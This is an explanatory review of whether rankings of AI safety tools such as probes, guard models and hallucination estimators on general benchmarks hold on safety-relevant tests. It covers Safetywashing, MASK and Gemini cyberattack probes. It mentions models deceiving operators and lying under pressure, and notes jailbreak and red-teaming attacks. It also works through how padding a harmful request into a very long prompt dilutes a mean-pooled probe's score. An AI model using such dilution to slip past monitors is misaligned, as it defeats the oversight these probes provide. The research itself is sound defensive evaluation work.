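# Whether benchmark rankings of AI safety techniques carry over to deception, jailbreaks and hallucination

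## What it means for a ranking to carry over

Large language models sometimes give dangerous instructions, confidently state falsehoods, or mislead their users. A safety technique is any tool that developers attach to a model to detect or prevent such behaviour.

A team working on AI safety usually has to choose one of several candidate tools. It would like to compare them on the failure it worries about, such as a model deceiving its operators during a long task, but recorded examples of that are scarce, and for some feared failures there are none. So the team scores the tools on a general benchmark, a test built from ordinary and plentiful material such as short factual questions or well-known harmful prompts. It picks the winner and hopes the same tool would also have won on a safety-relevant test, meaning one built from the failure itself. Scores may well be lower in the harder setting,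 but the choice was still right if the chosen tool remains the best of the candidates.

### What the tools take in and put out

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score. Its builders record the model's activations on labelled examples and fit a formula, often just a weighted sum, that scores bad examples high and good ones low. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), the probes had 12.6 million parameters, compared with the main model's 8 billion, and ran in under a millisecond, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

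A prompted judge is a language model that receives a transcript and an instruction, such as "rate from 1 to 10 how likely it is that the assistant is lying", and returns a rating or a verdict. It needs no training for the task, which makes it a natural alternative to the probe, and it is a strong one. According to the review of earlier work in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), Tillman and Mossing found in 2025 that probes beat plain prompting only when the probes have enough labelled examples.

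Guard models also read text, but they are trained specifically to detect hazards in it. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, for example, check requests against a list of hazards. Many can also label answers. A guard model runs separately from the main model, so its running time is added to the main model's.

A refusal defence changes how the main model handles a request, through extra training or a filter placed in front of it, so that the output is an answer or a refusal rather than a score. Evaluators count how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests the model turns away, and they need both counts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of models and found that those with better scores on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of needless refusal.

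An uncertainty estimator scores a model's answer, usually using further evidence about how the model arrived at it, and a high score is meant to indicate that the answer is unreliable. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, describe several families of estimators. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Others sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning, and still others ask the model afterwards whether its answer is true. Developers often use these scores to detect hallucinations (unsupported statements), although the scores were not specifically designed for that.

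### Scores, error rates and orders

Most of these tools put out a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Two error rates follow from that choice:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{harmful cases missed}}{\text{all harmful cases}}$$

A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name left over from wartime radar. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

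$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. In a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A team in that position cares about the false negative rate at a very low false positive rate, where two tools with the same AUROC can differ greatly.

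A ranking depends on the metric even when the test stays the same. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. The main metric is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

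To compare two orderings of the same *n* tools, one can use either of two rank correlations. Spearman's rho starts from the difference $d_i$ between each tool's rank on one test and its rank on the other. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of tools, and counts the pairs that both tests put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*D*). Without ties:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} \qquad\qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

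Both run from −1, when one ordering reverses the other, to 1, when they are identical.

### An invented example

The table below uses made-up numbers. It shows the AUROCs of five tools, A to E, on a general benchmark, and two possible sets of results for the same tools on a safety-relevant test.

| Tool | General benchmark | Safety test, if every score falls | Safety test, if the order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
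| A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| E | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The team picks A based on the benchmark. If every score then falls by 0.20, every rank difference is zero, rho and tau are both 1, and A is still the best tool available, even though the drop looks alarming. The team may decide that A's new score of 0.75 is too low to rely on, but that is a decision about whether to trust any of the five, since no other pick would have done better.

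If the order reverses, the average stays the same, so it doesn't show that anything has changed. The squared rank differences are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which sum to 40, so rho is 1 − 240/120 = −1. All ten pairs have changed places, so tau is also −1. The team has deployed the worst of its five tools and left one with an AUROC of 0.95 unused. A reordering, meaning a change in which tool beats which, can happen with or without a general fall in scores.

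Real reorderings are seldom this tidy. If A drops to last place and the others keep their order, rho is 0 and tau is 0.2. If only A and B trade places, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8, which suggests excellent agreement even though the team has picked the wrong tool. Swapping only D and E gives the same two values but doesn't affect the team's choice. A rank correlation is therefore best read alongside the top of the list and the gaps between scores, since tools with very close scores can swap places through sampling noise.

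### Three comparisons that look alike

Studies that report a reordering do not all compare the same kinds of test.

To match the team's problem, a study would compare how techniques rank on a general benchmark with how they rank on a safety-relevant test. For example, it could rank uncertainty estimators on short factual questions and then on unsupported claims in long summaries. Few studies make exactly this comparison.

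Many more studies test for distribution shift by comparing performance on data like the training data with performance on data that differ from it. Probes have a poor record in these tests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* lists one study in which probes had learned trigger words, and another in which their AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 once each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Such results cover only one kind of tool, so they bear on rankings only if rival tools face the same shift. There is some reason to expect the ranking to change under a shared shift, because a probe depends heavily on its training examples, while a prompted judge has had none for the task.

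Other studies compare one safety-relevant test with another. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising a harmful request from predicting a harmful answer. When a user asks for something violent and the model declines, the case counts as positive on a test of requests but negative on a test of answers. A tool could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other, though both would be called safety tests.

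Evidence of this last sort indirectly limits how far a general benchmark's ranking can carry over. A benchmark puts the tools in a single order, so if two safety-relevant tests produce different orders, the benchmark can match at most one of them completely.

### Ranking models is a different exercise

Much of the published work on whether benchmarks agree compares how several tests rank the same few dozen language models. Choosing a safety technique, however, means comparing techniques on a single model.

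The best-known study of the first sort is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mainly measured a model's general capability. To check, they took models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks (mathematics, common sense, medical questions and so on) and rescaled each benchmark's scores to the same mean and spread. They then extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. For chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score, then computed Spearman's rho between those scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher results always meant safer.

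| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.332 |
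| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreak suffixes | −0.284 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the researchers called any correlation under 0.40 low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could improve its results on those just by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

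*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024) is a summary that adamk, Ren and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, a reader named shash42 objected that correlations between capability and safety scores may arise because newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work done on them. The two scores would then rise together whatever the safety benchmark measured. adamk agreed that the correlations depend on which models and capability tests are included, and did not claim that they would persist.

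Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, with the share of safe records that models correctly judged safe on R-Judge. The correlation (rho) was −0.64 across seven models, an apparent trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of randomly drawn sets of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a strong correlation in a study of only a few tools may be due to chance. General knowledge correlated with success at ordinary tasks (+0.60) but had no consistent relation to safety. *ActBench* (2026) similarly found that ranking newer models by average usefulness did not reproduce their safety ranking, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings.

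Other follow-ups support the original worry. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by pressuring models to say something false and then asking them about the same fact neutrally. Over 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.873 with accuracy and at −0.599 with honesty, so a test that mixes the two would make large models look more honest than they are. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as grader predicted their agreement better than whether they measured the same concept.

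Only a limited part of this transfers to techniques. Models differ enormously in capability, and that alone can make two tests agree about them. When a team compares tools around a single model, the model's capability is the same for every tool, and this source of agreement disappears. Ren and colleagues ran into the difference with the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If $p$ is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence $c$, the score is the average of

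$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

and lower is better. The left-hand term is the calibration error. The right-hand term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so has a perfect calibration error of 0 and a score of 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time but always claims 99% is worse calibrated, and scores about 0.05. Across language models, better Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955. For comparing calibration methods on one model, the researchers allow that the same score may work well. They add that rules such as "hold the model constant" have been weak in practice, because later work ignores them.

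Agnimo and colleagues rank 46 uncertainty estimators on one test and then on another, using the same language model for both, and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

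## Confidence estimators across four kinds of hallucination

The study by Agnimo and colleagues comes unusually close to the comparison a safety team needs. One of its four tasks consists of short factual questions, the material on which researchers usually compare uncertainty estimators. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, list the tests behind 14 papers on such estimators, and 11 of the papers relied on question answering. The full set of tasks is:

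- Short answers. The model answers a question drawn from a Wikipedia page, and a second language model, acting as judge, compares the reply with a reference answer a few words long.
- Long texts. The model writes a passage of a few hundred words or less on a Wikipedia topic. The judge splits it into separate claims and checks each one.
- Faithfulness to a supplied document. The model summarises a text, answers questions about it or turns business data into prose. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the document does not support. One such stretch makes the whole answer a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.
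- Refusal. The questions concern things that do not exist, and the model ought to say it doesn't know them.

The estimators ran on three open models from 2023, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. With 7 to 13 billion parameters, they are small and weak by current standards. The choice was limited because the document task had annotated answers from only six models, and many of the estimators need token probabilities or other internal data that closed models don't reveal. The models' weakness also affects the measurements, because it leaves few correct answers to compare with wrong ones. Of the 1,767 short answers by Llama 2 7B in the comparison, only 130 were correct, and every AUROC for that model and task depends on them.

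### How the estimators arrive at a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest estimator, sequence probability, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote and takes the negative logarithm. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$:

$$U_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

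Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a score of 1.02. An answer twice as long, written with the same confidence, scores twice as high. A variant called perplexity divides the score by the number of tokens, $T$, to remove this effect.

Sequence probability penalises a model for hesitating between two words that mean the same. Claim-conditioned probability tries to avoid that. At each position it takes the ten most probable tokens and passes them to a separate model for natural language inference, which judges whether one piece of text implies or contradicts another. Suppose the model writes "physician" with probability 0.5, and the alternatives are "doctor" at 0.3, "lawyer" at 0.1 and some unrelated words. "Doctor" agrees with the chosen word, "lawyer" contradicts it, and the unrelated words drop out. The value at this position is

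$$\frac{0.5 + 0.3}{0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

where sequence probability would have used 0.5. The estimator multiplies these values over the whole answer and puts a minus sign in front, so that a higher score again means more uncertainty.

Semantic entropy looks at several answers to the same question. The study draws ten, but five are enough to show the method. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model produces the following (the probabilities are invented):

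| Sampled answer | Probability of that wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.10 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.05 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 0.05 | Melbourne |

The inference model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing by the total of 0.50 gives Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. The score is the entropy of these three numbers:

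$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

Without the grouping, the five wordings would give an entropy of 1.47, and much of that would only reflect different ways of saying "Canberra". If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, even when the model answers "Sydney" every time, so the method misses errors that the model makes consistently.

Several other estimators use the same ten samples differently. Pairwise disagreement is the average mismatch in meaning across all pairs of samples. One version counts a pair as matching when one answer implies the other, and another does so when the two don't contradict each other. Semantic density measures how closely the samples cluster in meaning around the model's main answer, giving more weight to probable samples. CocoaMSP multiplies the sequence-probability score by the average dissimilarity between samples.

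The attention score is computed from the model's internal attention weights. When the model processes a token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, which determine how much each contributes. The score uses each token's weight on itself in the middle layer. It sums the negative logarithms of these weights over all positions, including the question and any supplied document, and averages over the parallel attention units.

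Self-assessment is simpler. The evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". If the model's probabilities aren't available, the evaluator asks ten times and counts the "True" answers.

Density methods need training data. They average the model's activations over each answer to 1,000 training questions, fit a distribution to these averages, and measure how far a new answer's average lies from the centre. The idea is that a model is likely to go wrong on unfamiliar material.

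Not all the families score the answer under review. Semantic entropy and pairwise disagreement depend only on the question, because they are computed from fresh samples. This matters most in the document task, where the estimators had to judge annotated answers that already existed. Running an existing answer back through the model gives its sequence probability, but fresh samples can only indicate that the prompt tends to produce varied answers.

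### How well the order carries over

When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the task, the average Kendall's tau between rankings of estimators was 0.10 to 0.15, depending on the model. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs ranked in the same order on both tasks is $(1+\tau)/2$, or about 55 to 58 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A team that chooses an estimator by its ranking on another task can therefore expect to do little better than if it chose at random.

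The order of the estimators changed much less when the task stayed the same and only the model changed. The average tau was 0.71 for long texts and 0.62 for short answers, which means that more than 80 in 100 pairs of estimators kept the same order. It was only 0.35 for faithfulness to a document and 0.30 for refusal, so on those two tasks even a ranking from a test of the same task is an unreliable guide once the model changes.

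One pair of tasks matches fairly well despite the low average across tasks. In a rough calculation from the published AUROCs, averaged over the three models, tau is about 0.5 between short answers and long texts, about 0.1 between short answers and refusal, and close to zero between short answers and document faithfulness. This seems reasonable, since short answers and long texts both depend on what the model retains from its training data, while the document task supplies the relevant facts and the errors are departures from them.

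The table gives average AUROCs for a selection of estimators, with a bare count of the answer's tokens for comparison.

| Estimator | Short answers | Long texts | Faithfulness to a document | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Pairwise disagreement (implication) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
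| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise disagreement (contradiction) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Attention score | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Self-assessment | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Distance from training data (Mahalanobis) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

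A team that chose semantic density for its score of 0.75 on short answers would lose a little on long texts, where semantic density scores 0.59 and the best estimators reach 0.65. On the document task, semantic density scores 0.45, which is worse than guessing, while the attention score reaches 0.69. The gap is wider on refusal, at 0.42 against 0.73. The team would not have shortlisted the attention score, because it does worse than most other estimators on short answers.

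Claim-conditioned probability would have been a much better choice. It scores 0.03 lower on short answers but stays above 0.6 on all four tasks. Agnimo and colleagues name it and CocoaMSP as the best compromises between a high average score and a stable rank, with plain sequence probability as an alternative that needs less compute. They could identify these compromises only because they had results for all four tasks. The short-answer results alone give no reason to prefer claim-conditioned probability to the half-dozen estimators that score just above it.

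Some of these changes are noise. The AUROCs for a single model and task have standard deviations of roughly 0.01 to 0.04, so the order of the top estimators on short answers means little. The refusal results for Llama 2 7B are especially uncertain because that model correctly declined only 72 of 2,000 questions. But noise can't explain a fall from 0.75 to 0.45, and it would also have lowered the agreement between models, which reached 0.71 on long texts.

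The choice of model also affects the scores. On the document task, sequence probability scored 0.76 with Mistral but 0.53 with Llama 2 7B, which is barely better than chance. The three forms of self-assessment scored 0.63 to 0.67 with Llama 2 13B and 0.37 to 0.52 with the two smaller models. A larger model might be better at judging its own answers, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and none resembles a current frontier system.

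The lowest-ranked estimators vary less across tasks and models than the highest-ranked ones. The pure density methods were among the worst five in nearly every combination of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because a hallucinated answer still comes from the same model, so its activations needn't look unusual. Estimators that compare an answer's probability with and without the question also did badly. A short-question benchmark therefore seems more useful for discarding estimators than for picking one. One exception is the basic density method, which reached 0.60 on refusal with Llama 2 13B.

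Researchers had met a similar problem before large language models. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of making a classifier's stated confidence match its accuracy, both on ordinary test data and under distribution shift, such as increasingly blurred or noisy images. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained classifier's confidence using held-out examples, worked well on the ordinary data but fell behind as the shift grew. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, held up better. That work changed only the inputs, whereas the hallucination study also changes the task, which disrupts the ranking of methods.

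### When counting words works as well

The last row of the table makes it harder to interpret these scores as measures of uncertainty. On the document task with Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 estimators, the attention score, had 0.69. On refusal with the same model, the two tied at 0.87.

Answer length should help predict hallucinations in the document and refusal tasks. An answer to a document task counts as a hallucination if it contains even one unsupported stretch, and a longer answer has more room for one. In the refusal task, "I don't know of any such place" is short, while an invented description is longer. Length carries little information for the long texts because they are nearly all equally long. For example, 99.45% of the passages by Llama 2 13B reached the 256-token limit.

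Length also appears to explain much of the success of some leading estimators. The attention score is a sum over positions, so it grows with length, and its average AUROC is within 0.02 of the token count's on all four tasks. Sequence probability is also a sum, and dividing it by length to get perplexity lowers the average AUROC from 0.64 to 0.44 on the document task and from 0.67 to 0.43 on refusal. But with Mistral on the document task, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability both reached 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the token count, so length does not explain all of their success. A team that finds the attention score at the top of its own test should still check whether the token count does as well.

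This also helps explain the reordering. Estimators whose scores rise with answer length do well where long answers are more often wrong. A benchmark of short answers mostly rewards estimators that measure disagreement between samples, which do well where the model is trying to recall a fact.

### What counts as a hallucination

The comparisons so far have varied the estimators and kept the labels fixed. The decision about which answers count as hallucinations can also change the estimators' ranking, even when the questions, answers and scores stay the same.

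In the document task, annotators distinguished statements that conflict with the document from baseless ones, which the document simply doesn't support. When estimators are scored by AUROC on detecting whether an answer contains any error of a given type, their rankings for the two types are similar, with Spearman correlations of 0.61, 0.85 and 0.93 for the three models. Agnimo and colleagues also scored the estimators against the share of each answer that was affected, using the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed, with 1 for the best possible order of rejection and 0 for no gain over random rejection. On that measure, the correlations between the rankings for the two error types were negative, from −0.12 to −0.56, and none of the five best estimators for one type was among the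 five best for the other. The reversal depends on the metric, since ranking the estimators by how well their scores correlate with the affected share gave positive agreement between the two types for all three models.

For long texts, the label mixes accuracy with completeness. The evaluation combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a quota of 32, and counts a result below 0.5 as a failure. A passage with ten claims, all of them correct, scores

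$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 10/32}{1 + 10/32} \approx 0.48$$

and so goes down as a bad answer without containing a single error. This turned out to matter less than one might fear. Labels based only on accuracy and labels based only on completeness often disagreed about individual passages, but the rankings of estimators that they produced had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.96.

Changing the judge also had little effect on the rankings. The main results for the three tasks without human labels rely on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. When Agnimo and colleagues substituted a Qwen model of similar size, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.906 to 0.995. On Mistral's long texts, the two judges gave the same label to only 72% of passages, but the order of the estimators hardly changed. Neither result shows that the labels are correct, since the two judges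 could share a bias.

Older measures of correctness cause more trouble. Many studies count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words common to both, and treats a score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The paper introduces an estimator based on how many distinct directions the activations of sampled answers spread in. Tested against five others on four sets of questions and three models, the estimator had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 combinations. Its average lead over the runner-up was 0.002 to 0.003.

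In its common form, ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of two proportions, the shared words as a fraction of the answer and as a fraction of the reference. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital is Canberra", these proportions are 1/4 and 1, and the score is 0.4. The correct answer then counts as a hallucination because it is a full sentence, and any estimator whose score rises with length gets credit for detecting it. Santilli and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Agnimo and colleagues, found that a trivial length baseline could rival principled methods when the correctness measure has this bias.

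Ielanskyi and colleagues worked out when mistaken labels alter a ranking. If each label has the same chance $p$ of being flipped, regardless of the answer, then in a large sample

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped at random, an estimator at 0.80 drops to 0.74 and one at 0.70 drops to 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the better estimator stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Systematic mistakes, however, can change the order. If the measure always mislabels a certain kind of answer, such as correct full sentences, an estimator gains or loses depending on how it scores that kind.

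The same researchers also searched for the measure of correctness that made each estimator look best. Perplexity ranked among the top three in 12.5% of cases under their reference measure, an average over several language-model judges, and in 44% under the most favourable measure. The share rose from 12.5% to 50% for the probability of the least likely token in the answer, and from 31% to 56% for the length of the answer. A researcher who tried several measures and reported the most flattering one could make a mediocre method look competitive without falsifying anything. On two of the question sets, the rankings differed mainly by whether word overlap or judges measured correctness, which fits with how little the switch from Llama to Qwen changed.

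Judges still add variation, because the same judge can give a different verdict when asked again or with a different prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that, with a single judge, the standard deviation of an estimator's AUROC could reach 0.04, more than ten times the average lead that Wang, Wei and colleagues reported. To reduce this variation, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges cut the standard deviation roughly in half.

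They also propose tests that need no judge. Some tasks, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, have answers that a program can check exactly. Another test is whether an estimator's score rises when the input comes from an unfamiliar source or has been deliberately altered. These tests give cleaner labels, but they move the comparison to another task. If results on short factual questions can't predict which estimator will catch an unfaithful summary, there is no particular reason to expect results on programming problems to do better.

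The last proposal is to combine results from many tests using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. This makes it harder to win by choosing a favourable test. The combined rating helps researchers who want to know which method is strong in general, but it is less useful to a team concerned with a particular failure. The attention score could rank low overall and still be the best available method for summaries, so Agnimo and colleagues advise against choosing a detector from one aggregate ranking and recommend testing the candidates on the task where they will be used.

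## Misuse probes for Gemini on short and long inputs

Prompts to a public language model range from one-line questions to entire code repositories, and training a detector on the longest ones is expensive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes mostly on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. The results shaped the probes that Google has since added to Gemini. The short and long prompts test for the same failure, so this is a case of distribution shift between two safety-relevant tests.

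### How the probes combine token scores

Every probe in the study takes one activation vector per token, from a layer halfway through the model, and outputs one score for the whole prompt. The probes differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. Below, $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens.

A mean-pooled linear probe scores each token with a learned weight vector $w$ and averages the scores:

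$$f_{\text{linear}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 5 and every other token −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above 0 (these numbers are invented). A 100-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. If an attacker puts the same 20 tokens into a prompt of 900,000 tokens, roughly the length of the study's long prompts, the average falls to about −0.9999 and the probe misses it. The harmful tokens still score 5 each, but they are now a tiny share of the prompt.

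An attention probe lets some tokens count more than others. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, giving $y_j$, and then takes a weighted average:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{h,j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j) \qquad\qquad a_{h,j} = \frac{\exp(q_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(q_h \cdot y_k)}$$

The learned vector $v_h$ gives each token its score, and $q_h$ determines its weight. The probe has $H$ such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. Because the weights in each head sum to 1, enough harmless text can still outweigh a harmful passage. If $q \cdot y$ is 8 for the harmful tokens in the example and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts about 2,981 times as much as a harmless one. In the 100-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 99.9% of the weight and the score is 4.99. In the 900,000-token prompt, they get 6% and the score falls to −0.63.

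MultiMax, which the team introduced, replaces the average with the highest score in each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The maximum token score can only rise as text is added, so false alarms become more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and about 59% of the time at 900,000.

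The rolling-window attention probe is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. For one head:

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\exp(q \cdot y_j)\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\exp(q \cdot y_j)}$$

The window is always ten tokens long, so longer prompts don't dilute the signal. A stray high-scoring token causes a false alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours in the window.

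The study also included a moving-average probe that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It takes a trained linear probe, keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and reports the highest value reached. Two more designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at something like MultiMax on its own. Some probes use one rule in training and another in operation. For example, the team trained a rolling-window probe and then ran it with the MultiMax formula.

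### Nine test sets and one threshold

The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The table shows the inputs the probes received after training. A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

| Test set | Contents | Similar data in training | Similar data in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Everyday coding requests | Yes | Yes |
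| Short security questions | Harmless questions that resemble attacks | Yes | No |
| Security conversations | Harmless exchanges over several turns | Yes | No |
| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests padded with whole repositories | No | No |
| Short attacks | Requests for help with an attack, under 10,000 tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start innocently and turn malicious | Yes | No |
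| Long attacks | Harmful requests before, after or among repositories | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks in published jailbreak wordings | No | No |
| Red-teaming attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro retold as stories | No | No |

No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Even data of the same type come from different sources. For instance, the ordinary prompts used for validation contain no coding, while those used for testing are all about coding.

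For each probe, the team chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The published totals follow from this formula, where a bar means the average over the test sets in a group:

$$E = \frac{50\,\overline{\text{FPR}}_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,\overline{\text{FNR}}_{\text{attacks}} + 2\,\overline{\text{FPR}}_{\text{security}}}{57}$$

A false alarm on an ordinary prompt does the most harm because attacks are rare and such alarms would affect many innocent users. Flagging a harmless question about hacking does little harm. The validation data contained only short prompts, so the threshold did not reflect how scores change with length.

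### The order on short and long inputs

The plain attention probe missed 9.98% of the short attacks and 87.88% of the long ones. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. Both results are consistent with dilution.

Kramár and colleagues did not compute a rank correlation, but their results are enough to calculate one. The calculation below covers the twelve probes trained without long inputs. It averages each probe's false positive rate on ordinary prompts with its false negative rate on attacks, separately for short and long inputs. Figures are percentages, with ranks in brackets.

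| Probe | Short: false alarms | Short: misses | Short: average | Long: false alarms | Long: misses | Long: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window, run with MultiMax | 0.5 | 8.12 | 4.31 (1) | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.79 (1) |
| Rolling window, 20 heads, run with MultiMax | 0.4 | 8.35 | 4.38 (2) | 6.53 | 0.0 | 3.27 (5) |
| Rolling window | 0.7 | 8.58 | 4.64 (3) | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.13 (2) |
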